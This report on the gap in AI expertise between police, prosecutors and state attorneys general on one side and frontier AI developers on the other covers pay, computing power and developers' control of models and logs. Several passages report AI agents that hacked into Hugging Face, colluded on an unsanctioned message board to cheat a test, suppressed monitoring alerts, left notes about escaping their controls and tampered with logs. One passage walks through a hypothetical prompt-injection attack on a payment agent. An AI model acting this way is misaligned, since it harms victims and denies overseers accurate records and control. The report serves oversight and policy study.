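# The gap in AI expertise between public law enforcement and private AI developers

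## Which public agencies deal with AI developers, and what they lack

Police forces, public prosecutors and, in the United States, state attorneys general now have to deal with artificial intelligence both when offenders use it as a tool and when the companies that build it are accused of breaking the law. In either case, they have to understand a technology that somebody else made. The people who made it work mostly for a small number of private companies, which also control much of the computing power and keep the records of what their systems did. The gap in AI expertise is the difference between what these companies know about their systems and what a public agency can find out.

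### What each agency can do to a company

Police forces investigating suspected crimes can question a company's staff, search its premises and seize documents and devices, in many cases only with a warrant or a prosecutor's approval. In February 2026 French police searched the Paris office of X, Elon Musk's social media platform, with help from Europol, the European Union's police agency. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which relays a Deutsche Welle report, one of the suspicions was that the company had let its AI chatbot create sexualised deepfake images of women and children. An ordinary force may not have the specialists needed to read a model's safety settings or training records.

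Public prosecutors decide whether the evidence justifies a criminal charge and argue the case in court. In some countries they also direct the investigation. In the French case, the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation in May 2026, which put investigating judges in charge. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) adds that Musk had failed to appear for questioning on 20 April. The prosecutor asked the judges to place X Corp, the AI company xAI and its holding company under formal investigation, together with Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino. If these companies or people ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation. Formal investigation comes before any trial and exposes a company and its managers to trial and possible conviction.

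A US state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can sue companies on behalf of the public and, in some cases, prosecute them. Voters elect the attorney general in forty-three states, and all but two of the fifty work independently of the governor (Horton, 2025, *The Use and Misuse of Consumer Protection Enforcement Authority*). Attorneys general get most of their leverage over companies from consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. All fifty can bring civil suits under it, but only some can bring criminal cases.

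Their strongest tool is the civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that they can issue before filing suit and that legally requires the recipient to provide documents or testimony. To issue one, an attorney general needs only a reasonable suspicion that a company has broken consumer law or, in some states, a reasonable belief that an investigation would serve the public interest. The demand can also go to a third party that holds relevant information, and Horton finds that courts interpret "relevant" broadly. Most people who bring civil suits have no comparable power, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026), a law school text. The law firm Benesch lists these powers as a risk for AI companies and cites a 2024 Texas investigation into a healthcare technology company's claims about its generative AI product.

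Horton criticizes how attorneys general use this freedom, arguing that some pursue consumer cases for personal or partisan gain. One of the article's two case studies is California Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against Exxon Mobil. Bonta is now suing OpenAI, so he may well face the same complaint again.

California has used these powers in sequence against OpenAI. Bonta's office opened an investigation in September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers. By 2 October it had served a subpoena for details of OpenAI's model security, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and calling the company a "public nuisance" under state law. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking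 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is still running, to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it has further safety measures in place (Kveglis 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The request is part of a civil case that began on 1 June. Uthmeier had also widened an earlier probe of the company to cover possible criminal charges (Rohrer 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). One office can therefore pursue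 a civil suit and a criminal inquiry against the same company. To get the injunction, the office must persuade a judge that models hardly anyone outside the company has seen are dangerous.

### Frontier AI and who holds the facts about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. A developer is a company that trains these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. RUSI (2026), a London defence and security think tank, gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples, and the same three companies released stronger models before the end of the year. This report defines frontier AI by capability because any list of named models goes out of date.

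Frontier AI differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. This matters to an investigator because nobody can test a general-purpose model once and certify everything it might do. A breathalyser, by contrast, does one thing, and a laboratory can check how well it does it.

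An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. It might search a network, write a program, run it and try something else when the program fails. The UK government warned in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Agents also make an investigator's work harder, because the person who started the task may not know what steps the agent took, and the best record of them may be a log file.

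Usually the developer has that log file. Economists use the term information asymmetry when one party knows facts that the other needs and cannot easily obtain. In August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the July break-in, including notes that the company's agent had left for itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). The attorneys general knew enough to ask for the notes, but OpenAI had them. A letter of this kind guards against the loss of evidence but does not, by itself, give anyone else access to it.

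### Capacity and the capacity gap

Even an agency that obtains the records still has to do something with them. Capacity is what an agency needs to do a job, and it has four parts:

- skilled people, who can read the code, logs and test results and explain them in court;
- computing power, since running a large model or repeating a test takes costly specialised chips;
- access to models and records, including the version of a model that was running on the day in question;
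- money, which pays for much of the rest and also keeps a long case going.

The capacity gap is the difference between a public agency and the developers it deals with in any of these four areas. Strength in one area does not make up very well for weakness in another. A prosecutor with a million pages of agent logs still needs an engineer to interpret them, and a police force that hires a good engineer still needs to be able to run the model. More money helps with both problems up to a point, but an agency cannot buy a copy of a model that its developer declines to share.

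But an agency does not always need to match a developer on all four. How much it needs depends on its task, and public discussion of "police and AI" tends to treat several different tasks as one.

### Three jobs that need different knowledge

A police force may use AI in its own work, investigate AI-enabled crime (crime in which the offender uses AI as a tool), or investigate an AI developer. Progress on one can be mistaken for progress on all three. Researchers from Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, found that British law enforcement is poorly equipped against AI-enabled crime. Their recommendations included a dedicated AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency (NCA) and faster adoption of AI by law enforcement (Lancaster University, *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*). These may be good ideas,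 but they would do little to prepare a detective to question an AI developer.

A police force might consider buying software that drafts an officer's account of an arrest from body-camera recordings. The force must know how often the drafts are wrong, whether the software makes more errors with some accents, where the recordings go, and whether the first draft is kept so that a defence lawyer can compare it with the final report. The vendor has some of this information, and the force can demand it in the contract. The force can measure the error rate itself by checking a sample of drafts against the recordings. It has little need to know how the developer trained the underlying model, and it can decline to buy if the vendor's answers are poor.

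Fraud with a cloned voice is a harder case. The NCA estimates that fraud makes up 45% of all crime in England and Wales. Its *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) also finds that AI tools are making fraud more effective and lowering the barrier for offenders with little technical skill. Suppose a woman gets a call from what sounds like her son, in trouble and in need of money, and she sends it. To find out who called and where the money went, investigators go to the phone company and the bank, much as they would have twenty years ago. They also need to establish that the voice was artificial, if a recording exists, and which service produced it. The company behind that service, which need not be a frontier developer, may hold the offender's account, payment details and uploaded voice samples. It has less reason to resist requests for these records because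 it is a witness rather than a suspect. But if the offender used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there may be no account and no company with records to request.

When a developer's agents break into another company, as OpenAI's did to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, an agency must know what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, which safeguards were in place, and what the developer's staff knew about the danger beforehand. What the staff knew can decide a case, because liability often depends on what people knew or should have known. The victim has traces of the intrusion on its own servers, but nearly all the other evidence is held by the developer, which is now a possible defendant with its own lawyers. According to Boone, California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring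 alerts and disable monitoring. A state can build a case from what a developer has chosen to publish, but it must then find out what the developer left out.

A purchasing team, a fraud squad and an attorney general's office can all say they lack AI expertise and mean quite different things. The purchasing team can decline to buy, and the fraud squad can often build much of its case from bank records. Only an agency investigating a developer has to get its most important facts from the company it suspects and then judge them without that company's help.

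### Expertise without the power to arrest or charge

Some governments employ people who can judge such facts, but not in the police. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in 2023, says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority access to public supercomputers and early access to leading models. These resources cover all four parts of capacity, but the Institute cannot arrest anyone, search an office or bring a charge.

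The reason is legal. Powers to search, arrest and prosecute belong to particular offices, such as constable or prosecutor, and come with warrants, rules of evidence and review by courts. Knowing how a model works doesn't confer those powers. The UK government set up the Institute to improve its understanding of advanced AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document, which uses the body's original name, said that governments could regulate advanced AI effectively only if they understood it better, and that developers' own safety research followed no common standard. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records an April 2026 answer in which a minister still described the Institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions. If one of its scientists finds that a model will readily help with fraud, she can tell the developer, ministers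 or the police, but it is up to them to act.

The Institute "is not a regulator", in the words of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, and cannot require developers to show it their models. It relies on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither early access to models nor disclosure of incidents. In September 2026, for example, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the Institute regained access only after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

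Keeping the scientists separate from the police has an advantage, because a developer that opens its systems voluntarily would probably give less access to a visitor who could bring charges. The drawback is that a discovery may go no further than a research paper. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, concluded in July 2026 that the AI Security Institute had built world-class technical capacity but remained disconnected from regulatory action. The group called for a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access to models and to intervene over harms, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The nearest existing link to law enforcement is a criminal misuse team, announced in the ministerial statement *AI Security Institute* (2025). The team works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing,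 but its task is also research.

British ministers have sent mixed signals about seeking more power over AI companies. In October 2026 the government proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would give it wide discretion to inspect these companies and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). The power to inspect would not include the power to prosecute, so police and prosecutors would still have to understand what the inspectors had found and build any criminal case themselves.

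There are three main views on how to close the gap. The first is that public agencies should employ their own AI specialists. The second is that they should rely on outside experts, including third-party auditors, which are organisations outside both government and the developer that examine the developer's models or practices. The third is that agencies should rely on legal powers and disclosure duties, which oblige developers to hand over what they know.

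## Why knowledge of frontier AI sits mainly in private companies

Which remedies would work depends on why developers know so much more than public agencies. Developers can outbid almost anyone for specialists and chips, so money explains much of the gap in those two areas. Money explains less of the gap in access to models and records, because most of them are not for sale.

### Where the specialists work

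Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that 62.75% (288) of the people who finished a doctorate in AI in the United States and Canada in 2024 took jobs in industry, 31.59% went into academia and 1.96% (nine) went into government. The government figure covers federal, state, provincial and local bodies in both countries, so few of the nine, if any, are likely to have joined a police force.

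The share of new AI PhDs going into government has risen from 0.7% in 2021, and the share going into industry has fallen from a peak of 77% in 2022. Companies still hired slightly more of them in 2024 (288) than in 2022 (280), but academic hiring rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI treats this as evidence against a "brain drain" from universities. The growth in academic hiring also helps public agencies a little, since a prosecutor who cannot hire a specialist may be able to consult a professor. The longer-term shift has still been towards industry, which hired about 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020, according to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (*Science*, 2023).

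A doctorate is only a rough measure of expertise, since many good engineers don't have one. Counting the models each sector produces is a more direct measure. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one, by Stanford HAI's count. The research group Epoch AI selects these models by hand, using criteria such as technical advances and citations, so the list is not a census. But a share above 90% leaves little doubt that people learn to build such systems mainly in companies. Much of that learning happens on the job, for example when engineers have to find out why a training run failed after three weeks.

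According to Fortune (2026), fewer than 1,000 research scientists can build the most advanced language models. Public agencies do not need to compete for most of them. An air crash investigator has to understand how an engine fails but does not have to design one. Similarly, someone who has never trained a large model may still be able to read an AI agent's logs and spot a missing safeguard.

### What developers and governments pay

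Even so, developers pay their ordinary staff more than governments pay almost anyone. Anthropic's compensation cost averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year, according to the company's updated prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). This is a cost to the company rather than a salary, and shares make up a large part of pay at such companies. At OpenAI, stock awards alone average $1.5 million per worker, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026).

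The US federal government pays most of its professional staff on a scale called the General Schedule. In the San Francisco area, where both companies have their headquarters, the scale stops at $197,200 a year, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026). An average Anthropic employee costs the company that much in less than two months. The highest grade starts at $184,950 and reaches the limit at the third of its ten steps, so a senior specialist soon stops getting raises.

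Base salaries are a fairer comparison. *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026) lists the salaries OpenAI reported to the government when it hired foreign workers. Research scientists received between $245,000 and $685,000 before shares or bonuses. "Intelligence & Investigations" staff, whose title suggests work fairly close to a public investigator's, received between $320,000 and $382,500. The lowest-paid of them earned over 60% more than the federal ceiling.

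These filings cover only some of OpenAI's staff, and the General Schedule does not apply to state attorneys general or local police. Some specialists will accept the large pay cut that comes with working for the public, and an agency needs far fewer of them than a developer does.

### Who owns the computing power

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, which belonged to the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 AI chips, cost an estimated $7 billion in hardware and was more than fifty times as powerful as Summit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tracked about 500 such machines and found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share fell below 20%.

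Public machines' computing power grew 1.8-fold a year over this period, while private machines' grew 2.7-fold, Epoch AI calculates from the same data. The dataset captures only 10–20% of all capacity because many owners disclose little, but Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is broadly representative. In a separate Epoch AI count of chip ownership, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Government-backed "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that companies seem to own most of these projects too.

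Owning computing power matters less to an investigator than it might seem from these figures. Public bodies can rent private machines through the cloud, and the leading developers use only part of the available capacity, probably less than half according to Epoch AI. Most investigative work also needs only modest computing power. For example, checking whether a chatbot will write a fraudulent email means running a model, which takes far less computing power than training one.

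Renting computing power has a drawback when an agency is investigating the company that provides it. Google, for example, both develops frontier AI and rents out computing power, and an agency investigating Google would probably want to put its evidence somewhere else.

### What salaries cannot buy

Developers used to publish more about how they built their models. In 2020, about as many notable models had open training code as did not. Stanford HAI found that in 2025, 80 of 95 notable models were released without their training code, and only four had fully open-source code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the dataset size or the training time for several of their largest models.

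Developers released 45 of the 95 models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the company's machines and receive its answers. Customers don't get a copy of the model, so even a highly educated police analyst with a paid account sees only what any other customer sees. If a model is unreleased, the analyst cannot sign up to use it and may not know that it exists.

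The training records are just as hard to obtain, and they may matter more in court. Suppose a prosecutor wants to show that a company knew its chatbot would give dangerous advice. Testing the chatbot can show that it does so now, but the prosecutor needs test results and internal messages from before its release to learn whether staff saw the same behaviour then and what they did about it.

Usage data gives developers another advantage because it covers all their customers. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scripts for 400 phone calls, the developer can see the activity in one unusual account. The police may receive 400 separate complaints from dozens of towns, or none if the victims do not come forward. The company's investigators can therefore notice the scheme before the police do, but they may not report it.

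AI companies also control the logs of what AI agents did inside the company. The investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a useful case for judging what experts can learn without control over such records. Two of the three investigators came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were using an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

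But OpenAI decided what the three could see. According to Greenblatt (2026), it defined the incident as the week of 7 to 13 July, although the investigation also covered earlier dates. When the investigators noted that their transcripts were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a fuller set in mid-August. METR (2026) thanked the company for this and wrote that the broader data greatly strengthened the report. Wijk and colleagues also state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. By their account, the company cooperated. If it had refused, the investigators could have complained publicly, but they could not have forced it to hand anything over.

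### The speed of releases and the speed of hiring

OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025 and Google released 12, according to Stanford HAI. Public bodies move more slowly. Suppose an attorney general's office decides it needs a machine learning engineer. It asks for the money in the next budget, waits for the legislature, writes a job description, advertises, interviews and runs background checks. If this takes eighteen months, OpenAI would have released another 28 notable models at its 2025 rate, and the performance of the leading AI supercomputer, which has been doubling every nine months, would have quadrupled.

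Changing a rule can take longer than filling a post. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a US air quality standard in which officials needed three years to change a single number. They had to process 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page preamble to explain the result.

This contrast is easy to exaggerate. An engineer who understood the models of 2025 is still useful when the next ones come out, and an investigation usually concerns one version of one model on particular dates. The delay does more damage to the evidence, because by the time the engineer arrives, the developer may have replaced the model and deleted some of the logs, unless somebody has already ordered it to keep them. The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 gave such an order within weeks of the break-in, without needing an engineer.

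### If an agency could match industry pay

A public agency that matched developers' pay would spend about $26 million a year on a team of twenty, based on Anthropic's average cost per person. That is a large sum for a prosecutor's office but a small one for a national government. Such pay would probably attract some very good people.

Some of the people an agency recruited from AI developers would leave again. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year, despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Recruits would know how their former employer's systems worked when they left, but that knowledge would quickly become outdated. Many would also own shares in that company, so an agency could hardly assign them to a case against it until they had sold the shares. Even then, a defence lawyer might object.

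With enough money the agency could also rent computing power, but it would still lack access to the developer's models, records and staff. After the Hugging Face incident, METR listed what independent investigators need, according to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder. Investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They should have complete transcripts, or access to the environments in which the agents worked. They should also be able to interview staff and run automated searches of the training data to find out how often similar incidents had happened before. For a deeper inquiry, METR would add ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changes.

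A higher salary would not secure any of these things, because each one requires the developer's consent or a legal order that the developer obeys. An ablation test of a frontier model might also require the developer's data and training code, and computing power on the developer's scale. An agency that paid well would be in roughly the same position as METR's investigators in August, with capable people waiting for transcripts, except that it could issue a subpoena.

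Paying for expertise still helps. METR's investigators asked for more data because they could tell the first delivery was incomplete. A less expert team might have accepted it and ended the investigation, and people who don't know what a developer records are likely to subpoena the wrong things.

Money and legal power cannot close the whole gap, because the developer may not know what its agents did either. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their effort to deceive the test's scoring system. If an agent succeeds at something like this, the company's records will be wrong, and an investigator who obtains all of them will have the same false information.

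### What outsiders can already study

Some advanced AI is open to public study. Open-weight models with no restrictions on use were the second most common type of release in 2025, after models available through an API. A police laboratory does not need anyone's permission to remove the safeguards from one of these open-weight models and test how it behaves. This is a good way to train staff, and the results are direct evidence when an offender used the same model.

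Such models can be useful without being very large. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, achieves results comparable to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Outsiders can also work out some of what companies do not disclose. Epoch AI estimates the computing power used to train a model from the hardware and how long the developer used it, or from the model's design and training data. Researchers also publish more papers on AI each year, so an investigator can learn the general principles from public sources.

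Knowing the general principles of AI helps an investigator a great deal with AI-enabled crime, but less in a case against a developer. An investigator who has studied open models for years will know what kinds of safeguards a company could have used, and may recognise a poor excuse from the company. But she cannot learn from an open model which safeguards OpenAI was using in a particular month.

### Using AI to read the evidence

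AI might make up for some of the missing specialists. No small team can read everything that 1,200 agents wrote over several days. A language model can go through it in hours, pick out each passage where an agent discusses avoiding detection, and explain unfamiliar code in plain English. A detective can then read the original passages.

Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues that governments need expert agencies to deal with complicated technology, but that the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for courts and the public to check its work. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap" and argues that AI could offer a way out, because courts, Congress and the public could use it to ask questions about large records at much lower cost. These uses would need testing in each field, monitoring and legal safeguards, Caputo adds. The argument is about overseeing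 agencies, but it also applies fairly well to an agency that has to read a company's files.

The savings are real, but the model makes two kinds of errors. It may flag a harmless passage, which a human reader will soon notice. It may also miss an important one, and then nobody reads it. The only way to estimate how often this happens is to have a person read a random sample of the passages the model did not flag. That person needs to know what a suspicious passage looks like, so the agency still needs some expertise. It may be able to manage with three specialists instead of thirty, but trying with none would be unwise. There is a temptation to try, since US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI during the same two years when, as Caputo notes, the government was cutting its expert staff.

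A harder problem arises when the best tool for reading a developer's logs is the developer's own product. One critic of the Hugging Face investigation objected that the investigators had analysed the transcripts with AI models, including one responsible for some of the misconduct. Nobody has shown that this distorted the findings. But a model that had cooperated with other agents to cheat on a test is a questionable choice for analysing the evidence against them, because it might be biased in their favour, and a more capable model might hide that bias well.

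The company could also withdraw the product, change it partway through the case or raise the price. It might learn from the agency's questions which documents interested the investigators, unless the contract and the technical arrangements prevented this. Switching to a competitor's product would remove some of these risks, but the competitor might benefit from a finding that damaged the company.

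An open-weight model on the agency's own computers is the safest choice, even if it is weaker than the best commercial product. The company cannot see the questions or change the model, and a defence expert can run the same version on the same files to check the result. If the agency needs a stronger model, it can search the same logs with products from two different companies and examine the passages on which they disagree. Caputo proposes that government agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use in a decision, recording its purpose, test results and version. An investigator could keep the same kind of record for the court.

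How much the dependence matters varies with how the agency uses the tool. If the tool only finds passages, a person can check each one against the original log, and the log is the evidence. If the prosecutor relies on the tool's judgement that an agent meant to deceive, the court has to trust a tool that the defendant may have made.

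## The case for building AI expertise inside public agencies

An agency that cannot judge technical evidence has to rely on someone who can, and in a case against an AI developer, that may be the developer itself. Supporters of hiring specialists onto agency staff argue that this dependence affects which cases an agency brings and how they end. They also argue that an agency can build enough expertise to avoid it at a cost the public can bear. The dependence is real, but its effect on cases is harder to show, and the cost depends largely on whether agencies share their specialists.

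### Why supporters want specialists on the payroll

Governments have faced this problem with earlier technologies. By 1887 the railways had outgrown the institutions that governed them. Judges and legislators could not deal with railway rates quickly or skilfully enough, so expert commissions took over the job. That year Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first modern federal regulator, and staffed it with experts. Caputo starts from this history to argue for expert agencies, counts advanced AI among the risks that call for more expert government, and criticises the US Supreme Court for weakening it.

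The comparison between a railway commission and a prosecutor is loose, because the commission supervised a whole industry while a prosecutor brings one case at a time. But judges struggle with technical disputes in both settings. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted during a Supreme Court case about emissions rules, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A judge in a suit against an AI developer may be just as confused, but has little reason to prefer the agency's account to the company's if the agency does not understand its own evidence.

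In California, SB 69, a 2025 bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would require the attorney general to set up a programme to build AI expertise inside the state's Department of Justice. In a statement printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025), McNerney said that state institutions "lack the capacity and expertise to fully understand these powerful technologies". The committee's analyst made the more practical argument that the attorney general's office would need people to enforce the new AI-related laws proposed in a dozen other bills, on subjects from price-fixing algorithms to companion chatbots.

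The advocacy group Transparency Coalition.ai supported the bill, warning that without internal expertise the department could fall behind the private sector and lose the ability to hold AI systems accountable when they cause harm. It also hoped the programme would build knowledge that stays in the department. An employee can use what she has learned in the next case, but a consultant takes much of that knowledge with her when the contract ends.

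The state Senate passed SB 69 35–0, and the committee had no opposition on file. The bill was easy to support partly because it requires little. It sets no minimum size for the team, and it calls for "recruiting or training" legal and technical staff, so an attorney general could probably comply by sending a few lawyers to a training course.

Neither Caputo nor the bill's supporters cite a case against a developer that failed because the agency lacked specialists, but their claim about outcomes is plausible. An office without specialists will probably favour cases it can prove from the outside, such as a false statement in an advertisement, over cases about how a company tested its model. When it does sue, it may settle for a promise of better safeguards and then have nobody who can check whether the company kept it. It may also spend a year pursuing something that an engineer could have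 explained quickly.

### What a specialist does in a case

Imagine a developer sells an AI agent that pays its customers' bills. Over one weekend, the agent sends money from 600 customers to a fake supplier. The developer blames criminals who hid instructions to the agent in emailed invoices (a technique called prompt injection) and says nobody could have foreseen the attack. The state attorney general opens an investigation.

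The specialist starts by helping to draft the subpoena. A lawyer working alone might ask for all documents about the agent's safety, and the company could object that this is too broad or send two million pages. The specialist would ask for the version of the model that ran that weekend, the standing instructions the company had given it, a record of every email it read and every payment it made, and the results of any earlier tests with hidden instructions. She would also ask how long the company keeps each type of log, because the company may delete some within weeks.

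When the records arrive, she checks that they are complete. If the company's billing data show 600 affected customers and the logs cover only 540, she can ask for the missing 60 customers' logs. She then works out what the agent did and in what order. The logs might show that, on the Thursday before the attack, the agent stopped asking customers to confirm payments to new suppliers. A lawyer can then ask the company's engineers who made that change and why.

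Next, she tests the company's explanation by giving the same invoices many times to the same version of the model, which she may need a court order to get. If the agent obeys the hidden instructions in forty runs out of a hundred, the company should have noticed the problem in its own tests. If it obeys once in ten thousand runs, the company may well be telling the truth, and the office could narrow or drop the case, which saves money and is fairer to the company.

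In the last stage, testimony, the specialist helps the lawyers question the company's experts and may give evidence herself. Public agencies already do this in other technical fields. The National Crime Agency's counterfeit currency unit analysed 7,514 police submissions in 2025–26 and produced 667 expert witness statements, according to the agency's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026). AI agents are a harder subject than banknotes, because everyone agrees what a genuine banknote looks like, but there is no such agreement about what makes an AI agent safe enough.

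A jury might also discount testimony from someone who works for the office bringing the case. The office may do better to hire an independent expert for the trial and have its own specialist prepare the evidence. It would still need the specialist to judge whether the independent expert's work was sound.

### The proposal for an AI Crime Taskforce

Britain's best-known proposal for in-house expertise, in *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025), deals with criminals who use AI rather than the companies that build it. The report found that criminals were still in the early stages of using AI, but that AI-enabled crime was accelerating substantially, especially in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published it jointly with Lancaster University.

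The report's conclusion that British law enforcement is poorly equipped is based on four months of research, including interviews with people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe, according to Lancaster University. Interviews are a good way to find out what investigators think they lack, but they are less reliable for estimating how many investigations failed as a result.

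The AI Crime Taskforce that CETaS proposed would sit inside the NCA's National Cyber Crime Unit, with Home Office funding. According to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025), it would be the single point of contact on AI-enabled crime, collect data from police forces on offenders' methods, and maintain a central database of the AI tools they misuse. It would also look for points where criminals find AI hard to adopt, and work with companies and the security services to make adoption harder still.

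A database of misused tools could also help the taskforce investigate developers. If one company's product kept appearing in fraud cases, the taskforce would have reason to ask whether that company's safeguards were worse than its competitors'. Finding such a pattern would take years of consistent record-keeping, and the taskforce would learn little from the database about unreleased models.

The NCA told the technology news site The Stack in April 2025 that it would closely examine the recommendations, and that one of its directors, Alex Murray, was already overseeing a strategy on criminal use of AI as the first national policing lead for AI. When a justice minister was asked in October 2025 about progress on a collective response to AI-enabled crime, he said a group of senior officials from the police, the prosecution service and other bodies was "actively considering" one, according to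 Parallel Parliament.

The AI Crime Taskforce does not seem to exist. The NCA's account of its work in the year to March 2026 mentions an AI Agility Hub, which runs AI trials for the agency's own officers, and a new Online Crime Centre for fraud, but not the taskforce. The Home Office instead funded a national body with a much broader role, and Murray became its interim director.

### What PoliceAI is for

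The Home Office announced the National Centre for AI in Policing, known as Police.AI, in January 2026 and launched it on 10 June. The centre's funding is £75 million over three years, which is part of £115 million for a wider programme of AI and automation. Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) attributes the full £115 million to the centre. The centre has around 50 employees and works for all 43 police forces in England and Wales, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's release *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026).

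Most of the centre's work is to help police use AI. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an AI Lab that will test commercial products and open-source models, adapt them to British policing and advise forces on what to buy. The centre's first-year priorities include tools for preparing case files, deciding what evidence to disclose to the defence and searching CCTV footage. Such tools could save a lot of time. In one kidnapping case, an early trial of AI processed 800 hours of footage in three hours and led to an early guilty plea, according to *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*.

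A smaller part of the centre, the Policing AI Threat Hub, comes closer to what CETaS wanted. It will train forces to deal with AI-enabled crime, improve how they record it, supply tools for detecting deepfakes and help protect courts from AI-generated false evidence. The hub will therefore take on some of the taskforce's record-keeping. But CETaS wanted a unit that would disrupt criminal groups from inside an agency that investigates them, whereas the hub will mainly support investigations run by others. The government plans to move both PoliceAI and the NCA into a new National Police Service, which may narrow this difference. According to RUSI's *Police.AI*, the government has yet to settle the service's exact structure.

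The centre's published tasks do not include investigating developers, but some of its skills would transfer. An engineer who can measure how often a translation tool makes mistakes can also check a company's claims about its chatbot. British police may need such people soon. Since May 2026 it has been a crime to create, adapt or supply a tool that generates intimate images of people without their consent, and the makers of these tools can go to prison. Detectives who pursue them will have to work out how somebody built or modified a model. Most of these suspects will probably run small apps rather than frontier AI companies, so their cases are a reasonable place for police to start learning.

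### Whether small forces can share specialists

The usual solution is a national unit of machine learning engineers that any of the 43 forces can call on. Having every force hire its own would make no sense, because some would rarely have a case that needed them, and their engineers would lose their skills or leave.

The National Crime Agency (NCA) already runs a shared team of specialists for major crime, called Major Crime Investigative Support. Many forces handle only a few such investigations, so it would be neither cost-effective nor appropriate for them to keep their own specialists. In 2025–26 the team advised on about 2,400 cases and went out to forces about 1,800 times. PoliceAI applies the same reasoning to software. If several forces use the same model, one team can test its accuracy for all of them, including small forces that could not afford to test it themselves.

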